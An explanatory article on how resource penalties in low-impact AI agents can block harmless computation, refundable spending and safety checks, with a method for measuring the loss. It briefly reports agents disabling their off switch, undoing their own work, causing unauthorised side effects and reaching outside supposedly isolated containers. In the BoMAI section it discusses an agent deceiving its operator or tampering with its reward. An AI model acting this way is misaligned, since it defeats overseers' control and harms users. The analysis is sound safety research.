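# When resource penalties block harmless or careful actions in low-impact AI agents

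## What a resource penalty is and how it can block harmless actions

A resource penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that subtracts an amount proportional to the resources the agent uses, such as money, computing, energy or time. An agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and its objective is the numerical score it tries to maximize. The most obvious reason to penalize resource use is that somebody has to pay for the resources. Another reason is safety, in the hope that an agent that uses few resources will also cause little disturbance.

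Penalizing an agent for the resources it uses will often limit its impact. But some actions use a lot of resources and disturb almost nothing, and the penalty applies to them as though they did damage. If the penalty is large enough, the agent won't take those actions.

### The low-impact agent

A low-impact agent is designed to do its task while changing little else. "Impact" here means the change an action makes to the world beyond what the task requires. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns points for moving a box across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its path because its score doesn't account for vases. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the same problem arises with electrical sockets, walls and more things than anyone could list. Low-impact designs therefore discourage change in general, without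 naming each thing the agent must leave alone.

A modest goal is not enough protection, as the overfilled cauldron in the film *Fantasia* shows. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill the cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water long after he wants it to stop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, used the scene to explain the problem to an audience at Google. He was then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping advanced AI under control.

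In MIRI's transcript of the talk, the broom runs a program whose score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program keeps adding water even though this goal looks safely limited, with no bonus for a second cauldron or extra buckets. It picks the action with the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Even at 99.9 per cent, another bucket raises that probability slightly, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The score does not count the flooded floor.

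*Mild optimization*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the general point that if every outcome has a slightly better one that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy) to reach, an agent that always chooses the better one will end up using all the energy it can get.

Present-day agents cause smaller side effects, but they do so fairly often. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 leading models on 201 office tasks, in which agents caused side effects that the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 12.8 per cent among runs in which the agent reached its goal, and an evaluation that looked only at the goal would have counted all of those runs as successes. Side effects were more common when instructions were vague, but agents still made unauthorised changes in 8.4 per cent of runs on tasks with clear instructions and a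 trap in their structure.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's objective

The usual way to write down a low-impact agent comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task itself (filter this spam, cure this cancer), R is a measure of the agent's impact, and μ, the Greek letter mu, is a number that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. U is what remains, and the agent picks the plan with the highest U.

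Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper bound, though R has none. If an agent instead earned a point for every paperclip it made, without limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty, and the agent would accept an enormous impact to make them. If u runs only from 0 to 1, an agent that does nothing scores at least 0 on the task and incurs almost no penalty. No plan with μR above 1 can beat that, so the bound on u limits the impact the agent will accept. They also want a score near the maximum to be fairly easy to reach, so that the agent can do well without drastic measures.

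R is the hard part. Armstrong and Levinstein compare two worlds, one in which the AI turns on and one in which it never does because the start signal failed in a wire. In one version of the measure, they describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For every possible combination of values, they take its probability with the AI on and with the AI off. R is the largest gap between the two. The agent estimates R itself, so nobody has to measure the billions of facts, but the designer must then rely on the agent's own estimate of how much harm it will do.

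In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this line of work, Naiff and Goel (2023) break the problem into three parts. The agent needs a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model good enough to predict what its actions will lead to. They find unsolved difficulties in all three, some of them quite basic. For example, Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or as always changing, depending on how the designer represents the room.

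### Resource use in place of impact

A designer who has to ship something this year will be tempted to swap R for a quantity that already has a meter on it. Write C for the resources the agent uses, and the objective becomes

U = u − λC

where λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the penalty strength: the number that converts one unit of resource use into lost score. A higher λ is stricter. C is now a proxy, an easily measured quantity standing in for the one that matters.

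Resource use is easy to measure. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers who run AI agents to track tokens (word pieces) per completed task and computing hours per workflow. Bank accounts record spending and clocks record time. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, notes that machine-learning researchers already have ways to penalise a neural network for computing. In one method, the network has an output that sets the probability that it continues computing, and training penalises it for the time it takes.

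There is also a reasonable argument that resource use and impact go together. An agent with a simple goal becomes dangerous largely by acquiring resources. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) explains that one more unit of time, energy or material can produce one more unit of whatever the agent values, so the agent may never stop seeking more. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on avoiding side effects, gives the example of a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing hardware to become slightly more certain of its proof. A penalty on computing would directly discourage that plan, and it would also discourage less extreme failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026), an analysis of incidents with coding agents, counts 48 cases of financial loss, most of them from agents that set up more cloud infrastructure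 than the job needed.

The penalty also works on the broom. Suppose each trip to the well uses one unit of resources and λ is 0.001, so each trip carries a penalty of 0.001. The first several trips take the cauldron from empty to almost certainly full, which adds far more value than the penalty subtracts. Once the probability that the cauldron is full reaches 99.9 per cent, another trip can add at most 0.001, and in practice it adds less because it will not remove all the remaining doubt. The gain is then smaller than the penalty, so the broom stops without anyone having had to define a flood.

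A resource penalty lowers an agent's score for every unit of a resource it uses, starting with the first, so the agent may turn down a useful action even with nearly all of its budget unspent. A hard cap, by contrast, is a limit enforced from outside the agent, such as £500 or ten hours of computing, and use below the limit doesn't affect the score.

C is appealing, but it is a strange substitute for R. When Armstrong and Levinstein choose the facts that go into R, they explicitly exclude the AI's own electricity consumption. It differs between the two worlds simply because the AI is on in one of them, so it doesn't show whether the AI has done anything important. They would accept the consumption of an entire county, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise. A resource penalty on energy penalizes exactly the quantity they excluded. It also uses resource use as a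 proxy for impact, which is itself a proxy for harm. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other people, since nobody needs protecting from a side effect that everyone likes.

### Costly but harmless

The proxy can fail in two directions. Some harmful actions use few resources. For example, deleting files takes almost no computing, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code* lists destructive deletion as a major cause of lost data. A penalty on time can even encourage damage. The agent in LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* has a similar incentive, because its reward shrinks with every moment of delay, and it makes a huge mess as it sprints across a room.

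Other actions are costly but harmless, and the penalty discourages those for no good reason. They come in three main kinds.

Isolated computation is computing whose only intended effect outside its machines is a result given to the operator. For example, a school office computer might work all night on next term's timetable. By morning it has used hours of processor time, but the only change outside the computer is a page on the head teacher's desk. This assumes the computer really is isolated, which somebody has to establish.

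Reversible expenditure is spending that the agent can wholly or largely recover. For example, an assistant might book a refundable hotel room while its employer decides whether to attend a conference. If the penalty measures money when it leaves the account, the booking counts as several hundred pounds of impact, even though cancelling would return the money.

A check is an extra step the agent takes to catch an error before it causes harm, such as a test, a second calculation or a question to a person. For example, a furniture shop might call a customer to confirm the address before sending out a sofa. The call takes a few minutes, and the address is usually correct.

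### When an action is wrongly blocked

A costly action that the agent skips is not always a loss. The answer may not have been worth the computing, or the action may have carried some real risk, so the definition has to compare three quantities. Let v be the value of the action, meaning what it adds to the task score u over the best plan without it. Let h be its true impact cost, on the same scale as v: the score it would lose if the designer could measure impact properly. And let c be the extra resources it uses. A designer who could see everything would want the action whenever v is greater than h. The agent, which sees only the penalty, takes it whenever v is greater than λc. The action is wrongly blocked when

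h < v < λc

that is, when it is worth doing once its true impact is counted, but not worth the charge. (Assume that u already allows for the ordinary bill. If the electricity costs more than the answer is worth, skipping the calculation is just good housekeeping.)

In an invented example, an agent plans delivery routes for a small firm, and u runs from 0 to 1. A rule of thumb gives routes that score 0.85 after 5 minutes of computing. A thorough search on the firm's own machine gives 0.90 after 205 minutes. The search adds v = 0.05 but takes c = 200 more minutes, and its true impact, a warm room and a little electricity, might be h = 0.001. With λ at 0.001 per minute, the penalty for the extra time is 0.2, four times the gain. U is 0.845 for the rule of thumb and 0.695 for the search, so the agent uses the rule of thumb.

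Dividing v by c gives the blocking threshold, the penalty strength above which the agent skips the action. For the route search it is 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025 per minute. Lowering λ below that allows the search but also weakens the penalty on everything else the agent does. The search does about 0.000005 of harm per minute of computing, while a minute spent sending unwanted emails to the firm's customers might do thousands of times more. A single λ can match the harm of both only if a unit of resource does the same harm whatever the agent uses it for, and there is no reason to expect that.

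Naiff and Goel argue that if a measure of impact must be wrong, it should overestimate, because an agent that overestimates its impact merely does less than it could. That seems right for the route search, where the firm just burns some extra diesel. Their argument is less reassuring for checks. A check that prevents damage has a negative h, since the world ends up less disturbed with it than without it. Under the original objective, such a check would lower R, and the agent would get credit for that. Replacing R with C removes that credit. Unless the check also helps with the task, v is zero, so the blocking threshold is zero and any penalty will block the check.

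The operator may not notice when the penalty blocks a search, because the agent need not report it. The agent compares plans, finds that one using fewer resources has a higher U, and carries it out. Kinniment expects a general penalty on computing to favour simpler, faster strategies, because in practice it applies to carrying out a plan as well as to thinking about it. She also describes an extreme case in which the puzzles are so hard, or the penalty so high, that the best amount of computing is none, and the agent gives up as soon as it works this out. Someone might ask about an unsolved puzzle, but the delivery firm gets a complete set of routes every morning and would have to run the search itself to learn that better ones were available.

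## Deciding which costly actions are really low-impact

Judging whether a penalty has wrongly blocked an action requires an estimate of h, the action's true impact, which can't be measured directly. But for isolated computation, reversible expenditure and checks, a few questions are usually enough to determine whether h is close to zero and which facts would change the answer.

It helps to split the action into parts first. "Rewrite this program and release it" involves a long computation, which may disturb nothing, and a release, which may reach millions of people. Each part needs its own impact estimate. If nobody can answer a question about one part, the operator should assume that part has an impact until somebody finds out. The operator should also answer the questions personally, because an agent that can exempt itself from the resource penalty has a reason to call everything harmless.

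### Isolated computation

To judge whether a large computation is really low-impact, the operator should ask what leaves the machines, what the hardware and power would otherwise have been used for, and what people will do with the result.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the AI research organization Epoch AI, describes an expensive test in which five AI models tried to solve 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, mostly on larger budgets, which raised the total to five. The computing for all attempts cost over $220,000, including roughly $20,000 for the main run. Even at a penalty strength of 0.00001 per dollar, a resource penalty would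 subtract more than 2.2 from a task score that cannot exceed 1.

Very little left the machines. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that each attempt ran in two containers, or isolated software environments, without network access. The model worked in the first, with an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers in place of the internet. Only the text of its proof, written in the programming language Lean, passed to the second, where a program checked it. The model could tamper with its own copy of the proof software, but the altered copy stayed in the first container.

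An operator judging these runs would still have to confirm that they were isolated. Epoch AI paid for Astra by the token, so the model presumably ran on OpenAI's servers, with the text of every step travelling there and back. The additional attempts, which account for most of the cost, also varied the agent's configuration, so their isolation has to be confirmed separately. The design alone is not enough evidence, because supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems in July 2026. One way to check is to have someone try to break out of the container, and to keep the traffic logs where the agent cannot edit them.

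The question about hardware is easy for the school computer that works on a timetable overnight, since it would otherwise have been idle. It is harder for a busy machine, where the agent's work can displace other work. TurnTrout, a researcher who proposed measuring impact by changes in an agent's ability to achieve various goals, counts it as impact when resources go to one goal and are no longer available for others. If the agent rents computing at a market price, the bill reflects much of this impact, because other customers could have paid for the same machines. The bill is a poor guide when computing is free to the user. For example, an agent that fills a hospital's shared server on a weekday morning might pay nothing but delay everyone's scans.

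Computations that look the same can produce results with very different uses. One of Astra's proofs shows that any network with enough connections must contain every branching pattern of a certain size. Mathematicians will read it, and it may end up in the training data of later models, but it is hard to see how it could hurt anyone. Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to find cryptographic weaknesses, according to Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. That is less than half of Epoch AI's bill, but somebody could use a cryptographic weakness to read other people's private data, even if the search that found it was perfectly isolated.

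TurnTrout draws a related distinction between improving an algorithm for the task at hand and inventing a powerful, widely applicable one. The second makes its owner better able to achieve almost any goal, so it has far more impact, even if both take a week of computing. An operator can therefore ask how many other purposes the result would serve, and for whom.

A published result is also hard to take back. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. When Epoch AI compares later models, it plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff, because the model might have learned the answers.

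#### A case with a release at the end

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. People download it over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the busiest times. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not independent.

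This computing was mostly contained, but the copies of Claude sent their changes to the project's code repository, and test runs took place on outside build machines. The work also disrupted the machine it ran on, because some of Bun's stress tests use up every available network connection, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner used the operating system to limit memory and processor use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. If other people had shared the machine, those crashes would have counted as impact.

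The much larger effects came afterwards. Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May 2026, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using it in June. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, found the names of 563 Rust source files, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. The translation introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed, and Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version fixes.

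If Sumner had deleted the new code the day before the merge, hardly anyone outside the project would have noticed. A resource penalty would have been $165,000 for the code he could still delete and almost nothing for the merge, which took one button press.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a design meant to keep very heavy computing harmless. They worry that if an agent that learns by maximizing reward became capable enough, its best plan might be to take control of whatever delivers its reward and remove anyone who could interfere. Their design, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), removes the benefit of doing so.

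The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator after they leave the room, when the episode's rewards can no longer change.

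One objection is that a powerful search is risky regardless of what it can directly affect. If a search considers enough answers, it may find some that score well for reasons nobody intended, including answers that manipulate the person reading them. Isolating the system cannot prevent this, because the operator is supposed to read the answer and may carry it outside.

Cohen and colleagues reply that a capable search is dangerous when outside power would help it earn more reward, and that in their design it wouldn't. They argue that even an all-knowing BoMAI would carry on with its task. They accept that it might deceive the operator, since it earns reward for a convincing answer, correct or not. But they think people can fix this by trial and error. If a solution turned out to be wrong, a team could return to the room, ask for the best argument against the next proposal, and become better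 judges each time. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. They say the operator could defeat this threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

Cohen and colleagues themselves identify a gap in this reply. The agent has to learn how the world works, and it might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, even if the operator typed a different one. Until someone tampers with the memory, this belief fits the evidence just as well as the correct one. An agent with this belief could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would alter the memory.

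Their remedy is also a kind of resource penalty, but it applies to the agent's theories about the world. Each theory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory needed to run the theory during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing ten more units of memory cuts a theory's starting weight to about a thousandth. A theory that has to track the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, so a small enough β should rule it out. The agent's own total computing is not penalized.

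Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the agent eventually and permanently settling on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that harmful theories need more memory than harmless ones. Their evidence for this is modest. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of test environments, those built for larger environments used more memory.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about what happens before then. The hope is that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. No one could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

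An operator with a real agent can apply the reply by checking whether anything that happens after the result leaves the machine affects the agent's score. The delivery firm's route planner fails this check if its score depends on how much fuel the vans burn the next day. The Erdős runs come closer to passing, because a program in the second container decides whether a proof is valid and there is nobody to persuade. But Astra's tendencies come from training that took place elsewhere, for other purposes, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Some risk therefore remains in h even for a well-sealed calculation, and more remains when a person has to take the answer on trust.

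### Reversible expenditure

When an action spends money, the operator should ask how much of it will come back and when, who could refuse to return it, and what harm a refund would not undo.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, offer a general way to measure how much an action closes off. They compare the state of the world after the action, x, with a baseline state, b, in which the agent did nothing. For every possible state s, R(x, s) stands for how easily the agent could get from x to s. The penalty is then

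d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

The penalty therefore grows when states become harder to reach, and making other states easier to reach does not reduce it. In the simplest version, R is the probability of ever reaching a given state by the best available route, so the penalty counts only irreversible losses. In another version, R shrinks with every step needed to reach the state, so the penalty counts delays too.

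One test of relative reachability used a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. An older kind of penalty depends only on whether the agent can restore the exact baseline. It is at its maximum for both routes, because after pushing the box back the agent is standing on the wrong side of it. Agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because a box stuck in the corner rules out every arrangement with the box somewhere else. Agents with this penalty took the longer route.

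For example, suppose an agent pays a refundable deposit with a 98 per cent chance of getting it back after 30 days. For the single state in which the money is back in the account, the simplest version of R falls from 1 to 0.98, a loss of 0.02. If the agent spent the same sum and had no way to earn it back, the loss would be 1, or 50 times as much. If R also shrinks by 1 per cent for each day of waiting, the deposit's loss rises to about 0.275.

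The choice of baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Krakovna and colleagues used a baseline in which the agent had never acted, so the vase broke. Under the version that counts delays, the agent removed the vase, collected its points, and then put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. An agent that earned points for booking a venue might likewise cancel the booking once it had the points. The vase agent stopped doing this when the researchers compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

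Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability can account for the time needed to return to a state but not for other losses along the way, so a booking with a large cancellation fee might look fully reversible. It also gives every state equal weight, and the exact calculation is feasible only in toy worlds. TurnTrout adds that it doesn't discourage an agent from gathering power, and that an agent might even resist shutdown, because it can reach nothing once switched off. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents penalized only for lost states did disable their off switch when the baseline was the agent never acting. Relative reachability is not a complete safety measure, but it is right to judge a payment by what the agent can still reach afterward.

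#### Working out what a deposit costs

For a single payment, ordinary arithmetic is enough. Suppose an agent puts down a refundable deposit of $50,000 on a conference venue and holds it for 30 days. If the money would otherwise earn 6 per cent a year, the lost interest is

$50,000 × 0.06 × 30/365 ≈ $247

If there is a 2 per cent risk that the venue won't return the money, the expected loss is another $1,000. The deposit therefore costs about $1,247, and a penalty on the gross sum overstates the cost by a factor of about 40. This lowers the blocking threshold by the same factor, so the agent will turn down deposits it would accept if the penalty matched the real cost.

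The result depends heavily on how likely the refund is. If it were certain, the gross sum would overstate the cost by a factor of about 200. With a 10 per cent risk of losing the money, the cost would be $5,247 and the gross sum would overstate it by a factor of less than 10. Reading the cancellation terms is therefore more useful than finding a precise interest rate. The operator should also make sure that someone will cancel in time, since a refundable booking becomes an ordinary purchase if the agent crashes on the day of the deadline.

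An average can also hide a serious loss. A deposit costs $1,247 on average, but each time the firm loses either the interest or the whole $50,000. With a hundred deposits at unrelated venues, it should expect to lose about two, or $100,000. If one company owns all hundred venues and goes bankrupt, the firm could lose $5 million at once. A small business might reasonably refuse a deposit whose loss a large one would hardly notice.

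#### What a refund does not restore

Even a full refund does not restore the 30 days when the firm could have used the money for something else, the time people spent arranging and cancelling the booking, or the energy used. TurnTrout makes the point about energy with an agent that turns the planet into paperclips. Someone might eventually undo the damage, but the usable energy would be gone for good.

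Other people may also have lost an opportunity. While the agent held the venue, its owner may have turned away a wedding party, and the couple get nothing from the refund. A measure based only on the firm's bank account would miss their loss. If an agent books ten refundable venues to keep its options open, it spends almost nothing after refunds, but it keeps nine venues from other people for a month. A penalty on the gross sum discourages this harmful behavior, though a penalty on the number of bookings would be better.

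### Checks

Whether a check is low-impact depends on whom or what it affects besides the agent's own machines, and many of the most intensive checks affect nothing else. In one stage of the Bun translation, each group of four copies of Claude had one to write fixes, two that only looked for faults in them and one to apply the corrections. A resource penalty would have penalized the reviewers' reading, though it disturbed nobody.

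An action can also use a lot of computing but create very little work for people. After the translation, Sumner's team set up a program that continuously feeds unusual input to Bun to see what breaks. It has run parts of Bun 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

In the Erdős runs, a program decides whether each mathematical proof is valid. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with a project called First Proof, where thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions. Each submission had two or three referees, so the project required between 78 and 117 expert reviews, and the organizers would need a new set for every new AI system. However, the referees could judge originality and clarity, which the program cannot. The Erdős runs also involved some human checking, because Bloom personally reviewed the problem statements that software had translated into Lean.

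| Check | What it touches | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a calculation, or having a second model read a draft | The agent's own machines | Internal |
| Checking a formal proof or compiling code in a container | The agent's own machines | Internal, once someone has verified the isolation |
| Running tests on a copy of the system | The host machine, and anyone who shares it | Internal if the tests have firm limits on memory, disk and connections |
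| Running tests on shared build machines | Colleagues waiting for the same machines | A small burden that grows with use |
| Asking a person a question, or requesting an expert review | Someone's time and attention | A burden on people: count the requests |
| Placing a test order, or sending trial requests to a live service | Customers, records and other companies' systems | An action with its own impact |

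A test on a copy can unintentionally belong in the last row. If a copy of a shop's ordering system still holds real customers' email addresses, a trial order may send a real confirmation. Before calling such a test internal, the operator should check that every outgoing connection from the copy leads to another copy.

The number of checks matters as well. The furniture shop's call to confirm an address takes three minutes, and most customers would rather answer it than wait for a sofa that has gone to the wrong house. An agent that called about each of 10,000 orders would take up 500 hours of other people's time. It could avoid most of that by first comparing each address with a postal database, which takes little computing, and calling only the customers whose addresses don't match.

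## Measuring how often harmless actions are blocked and what that costs

To measure the downside of a resource penalty, an operator has to count useful actions that the agent never took. These are hard to find in the logs of an agent that already has the penalty.

### Why a penalized agent's logs hide the loss

The delivery firm's logs, for example, would contain none of the long route searches that the penalty blocked, so the firm couldn't tell from them how much diesel those searches would have saved.

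Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as a selection bias that occurs when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. Outcomes are available only for the defendants whom judges released, who may be quite different from those kept in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision.

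The problem is worse for agents in one respect, because a court has a list of the people it detained, while an agent that compares plans internally may leave no record of the ones it rejected. If the agent was trained under the penalty, it may no longer even generate heavily penalized plans. In either case, the logs would show neither the missing action nor what would have happened if the agent had taken it.

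The agent's overall success rate doesn't show how often a penalty blocks harmless actions. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), which examines when language models should use external tools, points out that a total score obscures whether individual tool calls were warranted. For example, a penalized agent might skip one useful calculation and three that would only have confused it, and finish with the same score it would have had without the penalty.

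### The measuring procedure

The operator therefore has to start from an agent without the penalty:

1. Run the agent with λ set to zero and record every action it proposes, with the resources each would use.
2. Draw a sample of those actions.
3. Measure or estimate the value v and the true impact cost h of each action in the sample.
4. Work out the charge λc for each action, at whatever penalty strength is under consideration.
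5. Count the actions with h < v < λc, and add up the value they would have produced.

An unpenalized agent might do real damage during the recording, so the operator can run it in a test environment, or let it propose actions with outside effects but stop it before it carries them out. An "action" should be something the agent could skip and still continue with the rest of the task.

Resource use should be recorded in the same unit the penalty uses, because different measures give different results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a framework for auditing what agents consume, treats resource use, money and risk as separate quantities. High resource use does not predict high monetary cost, and low token use does not limit risk. Raw token counts also understate what an agent with tools consumes, since each tool call adds its own processing and delay.

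#### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample wastes most of the raters' time. Suppose the agent proposed 10,000 actions, and only 200 of them used more than $100 of resources. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of these costly actions, which are the ones a penalty is likely to block. A better sample would contain 50 of the 200 costly actions and 50 of the 9,800 cheap ones, with the results weighted so that each costly action counts as 4 and each cheap one as 196.

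#### Measuring value

An operator who can replay a task can measure v instead of guessing it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, used replay to study when an overseer should take over from an agent. Like De-Arteaga and colleagues, they note that ordinary logs contain only the outcome of the action taken. They returned the agent to an earlier decision point, checked that the replay matched the original run step by step, and then carried out every available option from there. The same method works for a resource-intensive action: the operator runs the task once with the action and once without it, and v is the difference in the final score.

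Running each option once gives a noisy measurement, but the noise may be tolerable. Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the options five times at 72 decision points in each of two simulated environments. The best option changed at 4.2 per cent of the points in one environment and 8.3 per cent in the other, mostly where the options were nearly tied. A computer could restore both environments exactly, which is impossible with a live property market.

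*ToolGate* (2026) describes a less demanding method for actions that only gather information. An agent that works with text and images gives its best answer just before a tool call and again just after. A call is helpful if the answer changes from wrong to right and harmful if it changes from right to wrong. Few calls were helpful, and harmful calls were about as common. The method requires questions with known answers. It also doesn't count a call as helpful if its result becomes useful only several steps later, so it will undervalue the early stages of a long search.

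#### Estimating what nobody can replay

People have to estimate what would have happened when a blocked action can't be replayed. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment decision prevents them from observing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) divides patients into two groups, using the outcome where it is certain and experts' guesses about what would have happened where it isn't. The researchers accept that these guesses are imperfect. An operator measuring a penalty should likewise report replayed and estimated actions separately, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on opinion.

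Estimates of h need a unit. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) prices a model's error at the sum of money that would leave the user indifferent. The same method works for impact, as long as the rater asks what sum would leave whoever bears the impact indifferent. If a venue turned away a wedding party, the people to consider include the couple.

Raters may find it easier to start with a scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one from 0 to 10, with an example at several points. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a company's live database is a 7, and leaking the company's entire source code is a 10. The examples give raters a common reference, but someone still has to convert the scores to dollars before subtracting them from an amount such as $300. Anthropic had a model do the grading, which makes large samples practical, though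 people should grade some of the same actions to check whether they agree with the model.

Raters should not see c while they estimate h. A rater who sees a $3,000 bill may assume the action had a large impact, and the estimate of h would then partly reflect c, the proxy it is supposed to test. Having two people rate each action separately shows how much of the variation in h comes from disagreement between raters.

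#### Two figures to report

The share blocked is the number of wrongly blocked actions divided by the number of actions worth taking (those with v > h). Dividing by all actions instead would make almost any penalty look harmless, because most of an agent's actions use few resources.

The share of value lost weights each action by what it was worth:

share of value lost = (sum of v − h over wrongly blocked actions) / (sum of v − h over all actions worth taking)

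A penalty that blocks 2 per cent of worthwhile actions could have little effect, or it could block the few long searches the operator bought the agent to do.

Both figures have a margin of error. If raters examine a random sample of 200 worthwhile actions and the penalty would block 10 of them, the estimated share is 5 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent. The share of value lost is usually even less certain, because a few actions may account for most of the value.

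Once the ratings exist, the operator can recalculate both figures for any λ without running the agent again. The results are approximate because the calculation treats each action as a yes-or-no choice, although agents choose among alternative plans, and ignores how skipping one action changes later steps. It also uses the true c, whereas the agent relies on its own forecast of c. A sensible check is to run the penalized and unpenalized agents on the same new tasks and have people compare the finished work.

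### A worked example with six actions

The following actions and amounts are invented. Both v and c are in dollars, and v is what the action is worth after paying the ordinary price of the resources. A λ of 0.2 therefore subtracts a further 20 cents from the agent's score for each dollar of resources.

| Action | Value v | Resource use c | True impact cost h | Net value v − h | Blocking threshold v/c |
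|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small code fix | 200 | 10 | 5 | 195 | 20 |
| B: isolated search | 500 | 1,000 | 10 | 490 | 0.5 |
| C: refundable reservation | 300 | 2,000 | 20 | 280 | 0.15 |
| D: extra checks | 120 | 400 | 0 | 120 | 0.3 |
| E: careless mass email | 100 | 5 | 2,000 | −1,900 | 20 |
| F: buying up scarce capacity | 400 | 3,000 | 900 | −500 | 0.133 |

Actions A to D are worth taking and have a combined net value of $1,085. E and F do more harm than good. Raising λ has the following effects:

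| Penalty strength λ | Harmless actions lost | Share blocked | Share of value lost | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | None | 0% | 0% | F |
| 0.2 | C | 25% | 26% | F |
| 0.4 | C, D | 50% | 37% | F |
| 0.6 | B, C, D | 75% | 82% | F |
| Above 20 | A, B, C, D | 100% | 100% | E, F |

At 0.4, the penalty blocks half of the harmless actions but removes only 37 per cent of their value, because the extra checks are worth much less than the search. At 0.6, it also blocks the search, and the share of value lost exceeds the share of actions blocked.

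Stopping F saves the operator $500, which the operator should weigh against the losses the penalty causes. With λ at 0.2, the operator loses the reservation's $280 to save that $500. With λ at 0.6, the operator loses $890 to save the same $500, and so, on these two figures, would be better off without the penalty.

Only a λ between 0.133 and 0.15 blocks F and allows all four harmless actions. That range is too narrow to rely on, because two careful raters could easily differ by $40 on the value of holding a venue. If the reservation were worth $260, its blocking threshold would be 0.13, which is below F's, and any λ that blocked F would also block the reservation.

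The email is a different kind of failure, using $5 of resources but doing $2,000 of harm. It has the same threshold as the code fix. Any λ high enough to stop it also stops every other action in the table, so a resource penalty can prevent this email only by making the agent do nothing.

### What published studies have measured

No published study appears to measure how often actions are wrongly blocked in general task-solving agents. Several studies have measured something similar, and their methods would work for these agents too.

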